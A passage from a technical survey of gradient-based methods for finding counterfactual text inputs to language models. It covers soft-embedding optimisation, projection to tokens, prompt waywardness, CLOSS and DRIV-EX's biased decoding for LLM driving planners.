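The simplest alternative is to feed the soft embeddings directly to the model, optimise them without constraint, and project them to tokens only once the loss is low enough. The gradient is then exact, since the search needs no straight-through update. However, the loss can fall while the soft embeddings stay closest to their original tokens. If the decision in the toy example flipped at (0.95, 0.2), the projection would return "car", the unchanged input.

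*EmbedGrad* (2025), a method for improving prompts, reports that after optimisation the similarity between each soft embedding and the vocabulary still peaked sharply at the original token. This suited its aim of adjusting a prompt without losing its meaning. In a counterfactual search, however, projection would return the original tokens and so give no counterfactual. Even when projection returns new tokens, they may not have the same effect as the soft embeddings they replace.

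One fix is to test more tokens than the nearest one. At each position, Słowikowski and Majewski optimise a vector freely, list the closest tokens, and run the model on them in order until one reproduces the target. With up to 2,000 candidates per position, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly. Doubling the optimisation steps and allowing up to 10,000 candidates, about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, raised this to 97.5%. Like SIPIT's bans, this fix relies on testing one position at a time. Testing every combination of two candidates at each of 33 editable positions would take more than eight billion runs.

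### Penalising distance from real tokens

A search can also be designed to keep soft embeddings close to token embeddings from the start. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) did this in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* to find prompts that make a language model produce a chosen completion. They point out that most of embedding space lies between tokens, and that a solution found there would be useless.

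In a comment, Rumbelow gave the recipe. The search starts from sensible points, such as the centres of clusters of tokens or points close to the target output. It keeps every embedding at length 1, and it adds a penalty on the distance to the nearest token:

$$\mathcal{L}(e) + \omega \sum_i d\big(e_i, \text{Proj}_E(e_i)\big),$$

where $\omega$ is the weight of the penalty. The model still reads the soft embeddings, so this is different from DRIV-EX's proximity term, which measures the distance to the original text. Here any token will do.

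A penalty that is too strong brings the stagnation back. If the toy example has no length constraint and twice the squared distance to the nearest token is added to the loss, the vector moves in one step to (0.95, 0.2). It stays there, still nearest to "car", because the penalty's pull back towards "car" exactly cancels the gradient. A weaker penalty would let the vector move on, but a very weak one would let it settle between tokens again.

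### Mixing the vocabulary

Another approach replaces each soft embedding with a weighted average of all the token vectors. The search adjusts a score $z_v$ for each token $v$, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$e_i = \sum_{v \in V} w_v \, v, \qquad w_v = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. With scores of 0.10 for "car", 0.05 for "van" and 0 for "truck", a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, while a temperature of 0.05 gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A search usually starts at a high temperature, where it can blend many tokens, and lowers it until one token has nearly all the weight.

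The Gumbel-softmax version adds a random number $g_v = -\ln(-\ln r_v)$, where $r_v$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to each score before dividing by $\tau$. As the temperature approaches zero, the weights concentrate on a single random token, chosen with the probabilities that softmax gives for the original scores. This lets the search try different tokens while keeping the calculation differentiable. The Gumbel-sigmoid does the same for yes-or-no choices. *Explaining Fine Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals A Knowledge Graph Driven Framework* (2025) uses it to search for small changes to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts.

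A mixture is more constrained than a free vector, but it can still be misleading. Equal parts "car" and "truck" give (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.99 with "van". The model's input would be very similar to "van", even though "van" has no weight in the mixture. Cooling would then force a choice between "car" and "truck", which may not work on their own.

Bäuerle and Wexler found a case where the best answer was lost during cooling. For one neuron and one sentence, they checked every word in the vocabulary and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. But the weight of "hands" in the mixture became very low early on and could not recover. By the end, the only options left were the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

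### Adding noise and swapping tokens

Langevin sampling adds random noise to each gradient step. One of the earlier methods that Wen and colleagues tested, FluentPrompt, uses the update

$$e \leftarrow \text{Proj}_E\!\left[\,e - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(e) + \sqrt{2 \eta \beta}\; \xi \,\right],$$

where $\xi$ is a vector of standard normal noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. This search resets to a token after every step, but the noise gives it a chance to escape. In the toy example with $\beta = 0.1$, each step from "car" has about a 31% chance of landing nearer to another token. The noise can also carry the search back again, or to a token that makes things worse.

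Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) works directly on tokens rather than soft embeddings. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would change the loss (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026, *ADAPT*). In the toy example, the estimate is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two token vectors, which gives −0.52 for "van" and −1.00 for "truck". GCG samples swaps from the most promising tokens, runs the model on each resulting text, and keeps the best. It could therefore jump from "car" to "truck" in one round, but it needs many more model runs. Cardiel and colleagues sampled 512 candidates per round in their best GCG configuration.

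*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) compares most of these designs on a single task. Each method had to recover an input of one to ten random tokens from a small language model's scores for the next token.

| Search | Inputs recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| SODA: softmax mixture with a modified Adam | 79.5% |
| Free embeddings, projected at the end | 24.6% |
| Softmax mixture with ordinary Adam | 23.4% |
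| PIA: distance penalty, then a round of token swaps | 19.7% |
| PEZ | 14.1% |
| GCG | 11.8% |

The mixture alone made no difference. SODA, their own method, leads because its optimiser shrinks the scores towards zero at every step, regularly clears Adam's running averages, and leaves out a correction that Adam normally applies to them. Without the shrinking, recovery fell to 20.0%. How an optimiser gets out of bad regions may therefore matter more than how it represents the text.

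The ranking may not carry over to counterfactuals. In this task, a real text has a loss of exactly zero, so even a free search moves towards a point that corresponds to tokens. In a counterfactual search, the lowest loss may lie far from any token, which makes free embeddings riskier than the table suggests. However, many different edits can flip a decision, whereas only one text counts as a success here.

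### Distance and learning rate

The nearest token depends on what "near" means. For a soft embedding $e$ and a token vector $v$, the squared Euclidean distance is

$$\lVert e - v \rVert^2 = \lVert e \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - 2\, e \cdot v.$$

If all token vectors have the same length, as in the toy example, only the last term differs between tokens, so Euclidean distance ranks them as cosine similarity does. If "van" were twice as long, at (1.6, 1.2), the soft vector after step 2 would still project to "van" by cosine similarity but would be closer to "car" by Euclidean distance.

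Real token vectors differ in length. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed this in GPT models, although OpenAI's documentation appeared to contradict it, and rescaled the vectors. Słowikowski and Majewski compared cosine similarity, the dot product and the sum of absolute differences, and found that the last ranked the correct token closest to the top. They tested this on GPT-2 with freely optimised vectors, so the result may not hold for PEZ or for larger models.

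Learning rates vary even more. Słowikowski and Majewski tried values from 0.01 to 0.5 and chose 0.05, because larger steps overshot the small region around the correct token. Cardiel and colleagues chose 0.0075, while Skapars and colleagues ran PEZ at 1.7. Part of the difference comes from the optimiser, since Skapars and colleagues used plain gradient steps for PEZ. The effect of a given rate also depends on the scale of the embedding matrix. With Adam, 15 rounds at 0.0075 move each number in an embedding by roughly 0.11 at most, which may be far enough to pass several tokens in one model and none in another. Cardiel and colleagues tuned the rate on Llama3 and reused it for Mistral and Qwen2.5.

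### Restricting the search

DRIV-EX updates only the editable tokens. The other tokens stay fixed in the input and still affect the gradient. This keeps the fixed wording of the scene intact and makes the search easier. Bäuerle and Wexler had more success when they let one word change than when they let a whole sentence change. When they also let the special markers at the start and end of BERT's input change, the search failed completely.

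Changing many tokens at once is risky, even at editable positions. The gradient at each position estimates the effect of changing that token while the rest of the scene stays the same. Raising one car's speed and reducing its distance might each help a little, but together they could overshoot or cancel out. GCG avoids this by testing complete texts that each differ from the current one by a single token, whereas PEZ can change several tokens at once and evaluates their combined effect only in the next round.

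DRIV-EX also limits each soft embedding to projecting to one of the $K$ tokens nearest to the original token. In the tests by Cardiel and colleagues, the best value of $K$ was 50. With 33 editable tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this would cut the number of possible projected scenes from $10^{165}$ to about $10^{56}$, and it rules out wild substitutions such as a punctuation mark for a speed. The limit can also rule out the right answer, as it would in the toy example if $K$ were 2, because "car" could then become "van" but never "truck". The fluency model can still choose tokens outside the limit, so they may appear in the final scene.

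The evidence for the restriction is mixed. Cardiel and colleagues count a counterfactual as a success if it flips the digit, fits the template and stays similar to the original. When they added a limit of 25 neighbours to PEZ and slightly lowered the weight on the proximity term, the success rate rose for all three planners, from 42.9% to 57.1% for Mistral. In DRIV-EX with Llama3, adding only the neighbour limit lowered the success rate from 52.0% to 50.7%, a difference of one scene out of 75. The full method reached 61.3% by combining the limit with the proximity loss and a bias towards the original text during decoding. There is no result for the proximity loss and decoding bias without the limit, so the limit's contribution remains unclear.

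### Keeping every candidate

The last round may not give the best counterfactual. Suppose that "van" is enough to flip the decision in the toy example. The search finds "van" at step 2, but it continues to reduce the target-token loss and reaches "truck" by step 7. Both words flip the decision, but "van" has a cosine of 0.8 with the original and "truck" has a cosine of 0. A search that returned only its final projection, as the basic PEZ algorithm does, would return "truck", which is the larger change.

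DRIV-EX therefore keeps the candidate from every round. At the end, it discards those that don't make the target the most probable token and returns the remaining candidate closest to the original. If none flips the decision, it returns the one that gives the target the highest probability, which shows how near the search came but is not a counterfactual. CLOSS similarly draws candidate words from every step of its optimisation.

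Saving candidates adds almost no overhead, and longer runs do not always give better results. Cardiel and colleagues found that PEZ hardly improved with more iterations. They suggest that its best candidates appear early, before further optimisation damages the text.

### Fixed length and access to the weights

The search keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it can't answer some natural questions about a driving scene, such as whether the model would change lanes if the car at the right rear were removed. It can still move that car or change its speed. The search also can't change 98.21 to 101.20 if the tokenizer gives every digit its own token, because the new number has an extra digit. Llama3's tokenizer avoids this problem by putting up to three digits in one token.

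Methods that swap real tokens can handle changes in length more easily, because they only need to run the model on the longer or shorter text and compare the scores. Cardoso and colleagues tested a version of one such method, EPO, in which 15% of the operations were insertions and 15% were deletions, with prompts of 8 to 15 tokens. In DRIV-EX, an insertion would also disrupt the proximity term, because every later token would be compared with the wrong original token. The remaining option is to repeat the whole search for each length, as Skapars and colleagues say users of their method would have to do.

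The loop also needs the model's weights. Someone without access to them could run the search on an open model and try the resulting text on the closed one. Prompts can transfer between models. Those that Wen and colleagues optimised on GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a model about nine times larger, from 58.7% to 72.4% on a sentiment task. If a transferred edit flips the closed model's decision, it is a valid counterfactual for that model. But the search would have looked for a small change that crosses the open model's decision boundary, and a much smaller change might have flipped the closed model's decision.

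## Why projected tokens can misrepresent the optimised embeddings

A search over soft embeddings can reach a low loss and still produce no counterfactual. The model may give the target decision when it reads the optimised vectors, then return to its original decision when it reads the nearest tokens. This difference in behaviour is the projection gap. Measured with the target-token loss, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}}(\text{Proj}_E(e)) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}}(e).$$

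If the soft embeddings give "right" a probability of 0.90 and the projected tokens give it 0.08, their losses are 0.11 and 2.53, a gap of 2.42.

Most of the evidence on the gap between optimised embeddings and their projected tokens comes from soft prompts, which are short sequences of soft embeddings that researchers attach to every input of a task and train until the model does the task well. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests two reasons why the nearest tokens rarely work as well as the trained embeddings. Token vectors are spread thinly through a very large space, so an optimised vector is probably far from all of them. The model was also trained only on token vectors, so it may behave erratically on vectors that lie between them.

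Projection hides these distances because every vector has a nearest token, however far away it is. In the toy vocabulary of "car", "van" and "truck", "car" is the nearest token by cosine similarity for 43% of all directions, whatever the vector's length. Projection maps all of these vectors to "car", even though the model can respond differently to each of them.

### Prompt waywardness

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how far text and behaviour can come apart. Their hypothesis is that for every prompt length $L$, model $M$ and dataset $D$ there is a small $\Delta$ such that, for any text $p$ of $L$ tokens, some soft prompt $\tilde{e}$ satisfies

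$$|\ell(\tilde{e}; D_{\text{test}}) - \ell(e^*; D_{\text{test}})| < \Delta \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Proj}_E(\tilde{e}) = p.$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss on the task and $e^*$ is the best soft prompt of the same length. For any text, even instructions for a different task, one can find a soft prompt that projects to that text and does the original task almost as well as $e^*$.

To find such prompts, they minimised

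$$\ell(e; D_{\text{train}}) + \gamma \, \frac{1}{L} \lVert e - E(p) \rVert^2,$$

where $E(p)$ stands for the token vectors of the chosen text. Each search started at $E(p)$ and ran for 2,000 steps, usually with $\gamma = 0.01$. The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. They used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random passages from a large corpus. The table compares the resulting prompts with prompts trained without the distance penalty. Overlap is the F1 score between the words of the projection and those of the chosen text.

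| Task | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, tied to irrelevant text | Overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One of the passages was a line of code that keeps a number within limits. A soft prompt that projected to exactly that line sorted film reviews into five grades with 50.5% accuracy, about as well as an unconstrained prompt. The average relative loss of accuracy was about 1.5% whether the prompt was tied to a correct description of the task or to unrelated text.

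Khashabi and colleagues explain this with two properties of language models. First, projection maps infinitely many vectors to each token, which they prove for any nearest-neighbour rule based on a true distance. Second, the soft prompt enters before the first layer, so every later layer can amplify small differences between vectors that project to the same token. The second property predicts that waywardness should increase with model size, and it did. On two-class film reviews, the loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts were harder to control, with overlap below 60% at four tokens but nearly complete at 14 or more.

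The experiments support a slightly weaker claim than the hypothesis, which covers every model and text and requires an exact projection. They used one family of models, and the projection was often wrong by a word. Some of the wrong words hinted at the task. A prompt for grading film reviews, tied to a sentence ending in "passive sheep", projected to "terrible sheep" instead and scored 53.6%, compared with 51.2% for the exact projection. "Terrible" also appeared inside the line of code. But other wrong words were "Messi" and "GoPro", so a reader who did not know the task could not have told which words hinted at it.

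### From task prompts to single inputs

A counterfactual search that optimises soft embeddings freely closely resembles this experiment. It starts from the vectors of a given text, the original scene, and penalises distance from them. Waywardness suggests that other vectors close to these flip the decision but still project to the original scene. The proximity penalty favours such solutions because they lower the loss with the smallest change to the vectors. The search would then report success and return the scene unchanged.

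The problem may be worse for single inputs, since a counterfactual has to flip only one decision, while a soft prompt has to work on a whole dataset. An average driving scene also has 33 editable tokens, well above the length at which Khashabi and colleagues got nearly complete overlap. They mention using one prompt per input as a possible extension but did not test it. They also argue that gradients alone are unlikely to find a meaningful input for a chosen output. If the output is "Joe Biden", for example, the gradient can lead to an input that makes the name likely but is neither fluent nor about Joe Biden. They expect better results when the search can only swap words within a category, such as one colour for another. DRIV-EX's limit of 50 neighbours per token is a looser restriction of the same kind.

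The warning about interpreting projected soft prompts applies less directly to counterfactuals. People project a soft prompt to learn what it does, so an unrelated text misleads them even if the prompt works perfectly. A counterfactual explanation is a claim that the model's decision changes when the model is given the text itself. Anyone can check this by running the model on the text. If the decision flips, the claim holds whether or not the text resembles the vectors that led to it.

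Khashabi and colleagues also deliberately searched for wayward prompts, so we can't infer from the existence of such prompts how often an ordinary search ends at one. We need experiments that optimise the vectors without tying them to a misleading text to measure that.

### Early experiments on neurons

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) searched for five-word inputs that strongly activate chosen neurons. Their model was a small recurrent network trained on image captions, with one part that predicted the next word and another that predicted features of the image. When they optimised the embeddings without constraining them to match real words, the average cosine similarity between an optimised embedding and that of the nearest real word was only 0.24.

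They then replaced the vectors with real words and measured the activation again. As a baseline, they searched the captions for the five-word sequence that activated each neuron most. After projection, freely optimised embeddings and a softmax mixture of words both did worse than this baseline, and only the Gumbel-softmax version beat it. For one neuron, the best caption fragment was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44. Gumbel-softmax found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which still reached 64.46 after projection but is not a sequence anyone would write.

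Bäuerle and Wexler had less success with Gumbel-softmax on BERT, a much more complex model. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the neuron, and often could not get back to the starting activation. At each step they compared the activation from the mixture with the activation from the top-ranked real words, which directly measures the projection gap. The two activations had to converge as the temperature fell, because a mixture with all its weight on one token is the same as that token. In the run they show, the activation from the real words rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence quickly turned into gibberish.

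The same method worked better when the goal was to reproduce all the activations that a known sentence caused in one layer. At least one real sentence was certain to match this target perfectly, whereas a search for maximum activation has no such guarantee. Early layers were easiest to reproduce. In some layers, the search returned "venues" for "sites" and "interests" for "duties". Both studies used models that are small and old by current standards, so they are better evidence of how the gap arises than of how large it is today.

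### Recovering a known input

When the correct text is known, we can measure how often projection recovers it. Skapars and colleagues gave each method a model's next-token scores and found that plain embedding search recovered only about a quarter of the inputs, and PEZ about a seventh.

Plain search may fail so often because it has many more numbers to adjust than conditions to meet. The model computes all its next-token scores from a single final vector of 768 numbers, so matching the scores imposes at most 768 independent conditions. A ten-token input made of soft embeddings, each also 768 numbers long, has 7,680 adjustable numbers. In general, many soft inputs will therefore produce the same scores as the one real text, and nothing in the search favours the real one. The version that Skapars and colleagues describe stops as soon as the soft embeddings reproduce the scores, and returns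 the nearest tokens without running the model on them.

PEZ used ordinary gradient steps while the plain search used Adam, so PEZ's lower figure could come from the optimiser, from projecting inside the loop, or from both.

A counterfactual search has even less information to guide it than these methods did, because it requires only that one token be the most probable. Skapars and colleagues tested a similar case with their method, SODA, on inputs of up to three tokens. When they gave SODA one output token and no scores, 98.2% of the inputs it reported as solutions were not the original. The figure fell to 48.8% with ten output tokens and to zero with 50. Such inputs are false positives if the goal is to recover the original, but a counterfactual search can use any text that flips the decision. However, the decision loss does not favour the most informative text.

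Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, compared soft embeddings with a search over real tokens in more recent models. The goal was to make a model answer English prompts in German by adding a 20-token suffix. Instead of a target token, the loss used a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to push it towards some behaviour. The search looked for a suffix that would produce the same activations. The table gives the number of German answers to 30 prompts, at the same steering strength.

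| Suffix | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft embeddings | 29 | 28 |
| Real tokens, found by a version of GCG | 16 | 24 |

Akar then projected the soft suffixes to their nearest tokens by cosine similarity, and the projected suffixes produced no German answers. Suitable texts existed, since the token search found them, but the soft search had ended elsewhere in embedding space. At twice the steering strength, the token search succeeded on 26 and 29 prompts. Akar did not run PEZ, so it is unclear how much projecting inside the optimisation loop would have helped.

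The gap isn't always this large. In the clearest exception, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts a model that reads both images and text by training a few soft tokens, and replacing each of them with its nearest text token kept most of the improvement. By contrast, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* that soft prompts occupy different regions of embedding space from natural language. The size of the gap evidently depends on the model, the task and the training, so it has to be measured in each setting.

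An alternative to projection is to train a model to translate soft embeddings into text. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using pairs of soft prompts and task descriptions as training data. When used as prompts, the translations kept on average 32% of the soft prompts' performance. A counterfactual search would need a translator that returns an edited scene, because the planner could not have received a description of what the vectors do as its input.

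### Testing for a lost decision and for incoherent text

Even when the soft embeddings reach a low loss, projection can go wrong in two ways. The projected text may fail to flip the decision, as Akar's suffixes failed to produce German. Or it may flip the decision but be incoherent, like the words that Poerner and colleagues found for the pizza neuron.

One can check whether the projected text still produces the same decision by running the model on it and letting it write a new answer. The run should start from the printed text, because converting token IDs to text and back can change them. Suppose the search picks the tokens "11" and "0" for a speed. They print as "110", which Llama3's tokenizer reads as a single token. The planner then receives a different sequence from the one the search tested, and may decide differently.

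The usual test of fluency is perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises a language model:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P_F(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $P_F$ is the probability that a fluency model gives each token after the ones before it. Lower values mean more predictable text. For a counterfactual, the useful comparison is with the original scene, since a list of speeds and distances may look odd to a general language model even before anyone edits it.

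Perplexity is averaged over the whole text, so it can hide a single bad edit. If one token in a scene of 100 becomes a thousand times less probable and the others stay the same, perplexity rises by only 7%. The probability of each changed token is therefore worth checking too. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense, because repetition is easy to predict. When Patel and colleagues trained a prompt generator to minimise perplexity alone, it produced "Options" followed by a long run of "Info".

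### What projecting inside the loop solves

PEZ computes its loss on projected tokens in every round, so a low loss always belongs to a real token sequence and its measurements have no projection gap. It may still fail to find a text that works. Patel and colleagues trained prompts for T5-small, an early language model, to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. The best soft prompt reached 62% accuracy, while PEZ stayed at 38%, the same as no prompt. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model always answered "no" without a prompt and always answered "yes" with the soft prompt. If that is what happened, PEZ failed to find a text that made even this simple change.

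Nothing in the loop ensures that the projected tokens fit together. Projection selects each token using only the soft embedding at that position, but fluency depends on the neighbouring tokens. If the search is allowed to edit all three tokens of the speed "110.41", the middle vector might drift until its nearest token is a colon, giving "110:41 km/h". This change lowers the decision loss if it makes the target more likely. The proximity term adds only a small penalty, because the colon and the full stop probably have similar vectors.

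Patel and colleagues used GPT2-XL to score the fluency of projected soft prompts and PEZ prompts, where lower is better. PEZ scored somewhat better at 100 tokens (5.1 against 6.1) but worse at five (8.1 against 6.2). Natural text scored between 2.5 and 2.8. PEZ had not learned the task, so its scores reflect only the kind of text it ends up with, but they show that projecting in every round did not keep that text natural.

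Prompts that work can be just as unreadable. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used GCG to find prompts with the same effect as an ordinary one. For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", GCG found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to compare the answers that each prompt made likely. The garbled prompt's divergence from the original was 3.7, while that of GPT-4's readable guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", was 19.4. The odd tokens contributed to the effect, since random replacements damaged the garbled prompts more than natural ones.

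An obvious remedy is to add a fluency penalty to the loss. However, if the search measures the decision on soft embeddings and fluency on their projection, waywardness allows a solution that scores well on both but is useless, because the readable text plays no part in flipping the decision. Computing both terms on the same tokens prevents this, but the two goals still compete. Melamed and colleagues found that the version without a fluency penalty came closer to the original prompt's behaviour in 70% of comparisons. Patel and colleagues, using another method that works on real tokens, saw accuracy on film reviews fall from 81% to 71% under a light penalty, while the five-word prompt only changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely".

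Cardiel and colleagues also report that projecting their optimised embeddings often gives incoherent text, even though each search starts from a well-formed scene. They therefore use the embeddings only to guide a separate fluency model, which rewrites the scene. The rewritten scene can differ from the tokens the loop used to compute its loss, so it must also pass a test in a fresh run.

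## Turning the search result into readable, minimal text

CLOSS and DRIV-EX both use a language model to choose the words of the counterfactual, with the optimised embeddings as a guide. CLOSS collects possible substitutions and applies them to the original text one at a time until the label flips. DRIV-EX writes a complete edited scene description in every round, and an optional last step undoes edits that aren't needed to flip the label.

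### Candidate words in CLOSS

CLOSS begins by optimising the embeddings for 30 steps. Pope and Fern tested it on classifiers built from BERT and RoBERTa. These models are encoders, which process a whole text at once and turn each position into a vector that reflects the words on both sides of it. Before such a model becomes a classifier, it is trained to fill in hidden words using a language-modelling head, a final layer that converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

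CLOSS passes the embeddings from each optimisation step through the classifier's encoder and then through a language-modelling head. The head scores how well each token would fit at each position, given that the whole text has shifted towards the target label. Nearest-token projection uses only the soft embedding at one position, whereas these scores also reflect the context.

The original head doesn't suit the classifier, because training on the classification task changed the encoder's output vectors. Pope and Fern therefore retrain the head to work with the classifier's encoder. They use only the 1,000 texts they want to explain, so the retraining is quick.

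At each step, CLOSS adds one token to each position's candidate list, choosing the highest-scoring token that is neither the original nor already listed. After 30 steps, every position has 30 candidates. To shorten the search, CLOSS then multiplies each position's embedding, element by element, by the gradient of the classifier's output and ranks the positions by the size of the result. It keeps the top 15%, which is also the largest share of the text it may change.

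In a text of 80 tokens, this leaves 12 positions with 30 candidate tokens each, or 360 possible substitutions. Each position can also keep its original token, so there are $31^{12}$, or about $8 \times 10^{17}$, possible texts.

### Scoring substitutions in combination

Testing each substitution alone would take only 360 runs, but it would miss substitutions that work only together. In Pope and Fern's example, a review begins "Excellent documentary that still manages to shock and enlighten". CLOSS made it negative by changing the first two words to "Very pathetic", and the effect of each change seemed to depend on the other.

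CLOSS therefore estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and measure how much a player adds to a team on average. Here the players are substitutions, and a team $L$ is a set of substitutions at different positions. Its value $V(L)$ is the amount by which it raises the classifier's probability for the target label. The score of a substitution $s$ is

$$SV(s) = \overline{V}_{\text{with } s} - \overline{V}_{\text{without } s},$$

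where the first term is the average value of the teams that include $s$ and the second is the average value of those that don't. A standard Shapley value averages over teams of every size. To save computation, Pope and Fern consider only teams that change half of the selected positions.

Suppose there are three substitutions, A, B and C. Alone, C raises the target's probability by 0.15, while A and B raise it by 0.05 each. A and B together raise it by 0.60, and either of them with C raises it by 0.20. Testing the edits one at a time would rank C first. With teams of two, A scores $(0.60 + 0.20)/2 - 0.20 = 0.20$, B scores the same, and C scores $0.20 - 0.60 = -0.40$, so the search would try A and B first.

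CLOSS estimates the averages from a random sample of teams. Each run of the classifier on a team of six tests all six substitutions, so 300 runs test each of the 360 substitutions five times on average. Longer texts also take 300 runs, because team size grows with the number of substitutions.

### Building the counterfactual

The last step is a beam search that starts from the unchanged text. At each stage, it makes up to 15 new versions of each text it has kept, each adding one substitution with a high Shapley value. It then runs the classifier on the new versions, scores each by the target's probability minus the fraction of tokens changed, and keeps the top 15.

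The search stops as soon as a text flips the label. Each stage adds one substitution, so no text the search tried flips the label with fewer edits, though one outside the beam might. On IMDB film reviews, with RoBERTa as the classifier, successful counterfactuals changed 3.1% of the tokens, or about two in a review of average length. In a warm review of an episode of the detective series *Columbo*, changing "best" to "worse" was enough to flip the label.

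The beam search does not measure fluency. The language-modelling head proposed each word to fit the soft embeddings around it, but in the final text the word is surrounded by real tokens, some of them also new. The results can therefore be odd, as when "I loved this mini series" became "I lovedoo mini series" in one review. Pope and Fern suggest that CLOSS distorts words in this way because it cannot delete them.

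### Removing parts of CLOSS

Pope and Fern removed each part in turn to measure its contribution. The table shows their results for RoBERTa on IMDB reviews. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, and lower perplexity is better.

| Version | Failed to flip | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLOSS | 4.2% | 3.13% | 72.4 |
| No embedding optimisation | 7.3% | 3.25% | 63.3 |
| Head not retrained | 5.5% | 3.2% | 73.7 |
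| No Shapley values | 9.4% | 5.73% | 84.5 |

Without embedding optimisation, CLOSS more often fails to flip the model's decision, but it produces more natural text. Pope and Fern explain that optimisation makes a flip more likely but can produce embeddings unlike those of any text the language model has seen. They recommend omitting it where natural wording matters most.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the optimisation, because the version without it takes its candidates from the original pre-trained model and so also lacks the classifier's encoder and the retrained head. Even this version flipped 92.7% of the reviews, so most flips evidently don't need gradient descent on the embeddings. Across both classifiers and a second task, deciding whether a passage answers a question, its failure rate was 2.1 to 4.3 percentage points higher than full CLOSS's.

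Shapley values matter more, particularly for minimality. Without them, the search ranks substitutions only by the importance of their position and changes almost twice as many tokens. A wider beam did not make up for their absence. On longer reviews, using more runs to estimate the Shapley values reduced the total number of runs, because the beam search finished sooner.

Most of the remaining failures come from a shortage of good candidates. When Pope and Fern raised the number of candidates per position from 30 to 300, failures for RoBERTa on IMDB fell to 0.4%. That setting also controls the number of optimisation steps, so longer optimisation may have contributed. Widening the beam from 15 to 100 reduced failures to 0.9%.

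### Biased decoding in DRIV-EX

Unlike encoders, the driving planners Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 predict each token only from the text before it, so they cannot use what follows a word to score it. DRIV-EX therefore has a fluency model rewrite the scene from left to right, and biases that model's choices towards the tokens that the gradient search found.

This technique comes from research on controlling what language models write. *BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) adds an adjustable number to the model's logit for every vocabulary token at each step, and tunes these numbers by gradient descent until the text has the wanted property, such as a positive tone. It still generates each token based on the text so far, whereas earlier methods often adjusted all positions at once and ignored how each token depends on the ones before it. When people compared BOLT's positive and negative sentences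 with those of two earlier methods, they judged BOLT's the most fluent in 74.4% of cases.

Pynadath and Zhang (2025) report in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* that BOLT's text becomes less fluent as tuning continues. Their method, DAB, picks a real token for each position and penalises every other token by its distance from that one. Similar words get only a small penalty, so the model can choose whichever of them suits the sentence. When the task was to write positive text, an outside classifier gave DAB's sentences an average probability of 0.975 of being positive, compared with 0.878 for BOLT's. DAB's perplexity was slightly worse, at 11.8 against BOLT's 9.9.

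Cardiel and colleagues use DAB's penalty but get the preferred tokens from the PEZ-style loop. For position $i$, they compute the squared distance of every vocabulary token $v$ from the projected token:

$$b_{i,v} = \lVert v - \text{Proj}_E(e_i) \rVert^2.$$

These distances may be much larger or smaller than the fluency model's logits $\ell_i$. A scaling factor gives the two lists of numbers the same overall length:

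$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \ell_i \rVert}{\lVert b_i \rVert}.$$

The decoder then subtracts the rescaled distance, multiplied by a weight $w$, and picks the token with the highest result:

$$x_i = \arg\max_{v \in V} \big(\ell_{i,v} - w \, r_i \, b_{i,v}\big).$$

The fluency model must share the planner's vocabulary and embeddings, so Cardiel and colleagues build both from the same base model. They train the planner to write the answers and the fluency model to write the scene descriptions. "Fluent" here means typical of the highD scenes. Without any bias, the Llama3 version describes a truck travelling at 90.40 km/h in the middle lane of a three-lane highway, with six vehicles around it.

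When decoding from left to right, the fluency model selects each token without using the text that follows. In the template, the vehicle's velocity comes before its track over the last two seconds, so the model cannot detect when a new velocity disagrees with the track.

### A three-token example

Consider again the vocabulary of car (1, 0), van (0.8, 0.6) and truck (0, 1). The original token is "car", and the search has moved the soft embedding far enough to project to "truck". If the fluency model gives "car" a logit of 4, "van" 0 and "truck" 3, it would output "car" on its own.

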